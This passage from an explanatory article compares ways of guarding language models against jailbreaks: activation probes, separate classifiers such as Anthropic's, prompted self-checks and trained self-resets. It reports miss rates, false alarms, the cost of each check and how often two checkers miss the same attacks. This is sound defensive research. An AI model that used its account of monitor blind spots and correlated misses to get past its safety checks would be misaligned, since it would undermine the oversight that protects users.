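Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model already calculates the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 400,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

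Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate for the part they share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can rate the beginning harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training to keep one unusual token from causing a false alarm.

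They compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in a public collection of chatbot conversations, so this is the most clearly like-for-like comparison between a separate classifier and a judge that uses the generator's own state. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

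Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe was therefore not redundant, even though it shares a network with the generator. The researchers chose the best weighting for each combination on the test data, which slightly overstates their performance, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

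In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

### Do two checkers make different mistakes?

A rough test using SelfDefend's results suggests that similar checkers tend to miss the same attacks. Its two fine-tuned versions both start from Llama 2 7B and learned from GPT-4's verdicts on the same requests. On the attacks against GPT-3.5, the direct version missed 25% and the intent version missed 19%. If their errors had been independent within each kind of attack, both versions would have missed about 7.5% of the same attacks, but they both missed 12.8%.

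The second checker still helped, but less than it would have if its errors had been independent of the first checker's. Checkers that have different base models and training data, or that use different kinds of evidence, as the probe does, should share fewer errors.

### The best case for each design

Prompted self-checks are most useful when the rules are unusual or change often. A developer can rewrite the checking question and test it the same day, even when using another company's model whose weights they can't change. The model has to be capable, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows, and each check needs another call to the model.

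Training a model to check itself suits a developer that already trains its own models. It can add reset examples to training it would do anyway, and it doesn't have to run a second model. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also compared resets with an outside check by letting the ordinary model answer twice and keeping the safer answer, as a separate classifier would. The kept answers were still less safe than single answers from the model that could reset. The comparison doesn't show that resets beat blocking, because a service could have withheld both answers if the classifier flagged them.

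A separate classifier has the strongest case when a large service has to prevent a narrow but very serious kind of harm. One classifier can guard several models, and developers can update it without changing those models or risking their other abilities. Preparing its training data takes work, though. With Anthropic's method, developers who want to cover a new danger have to add entries to the constitution, create new examples and train the classifier again.

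A probe takes much less compute to run, but it reads the activations of one particular model, so the developer must train a new one whenever that model changes. This takes less effort than training a full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on only about a quarter of their examples and found that more didn't help. A company that reaches its model only through another company's service usually can't use a probe, because it can't access the activations.
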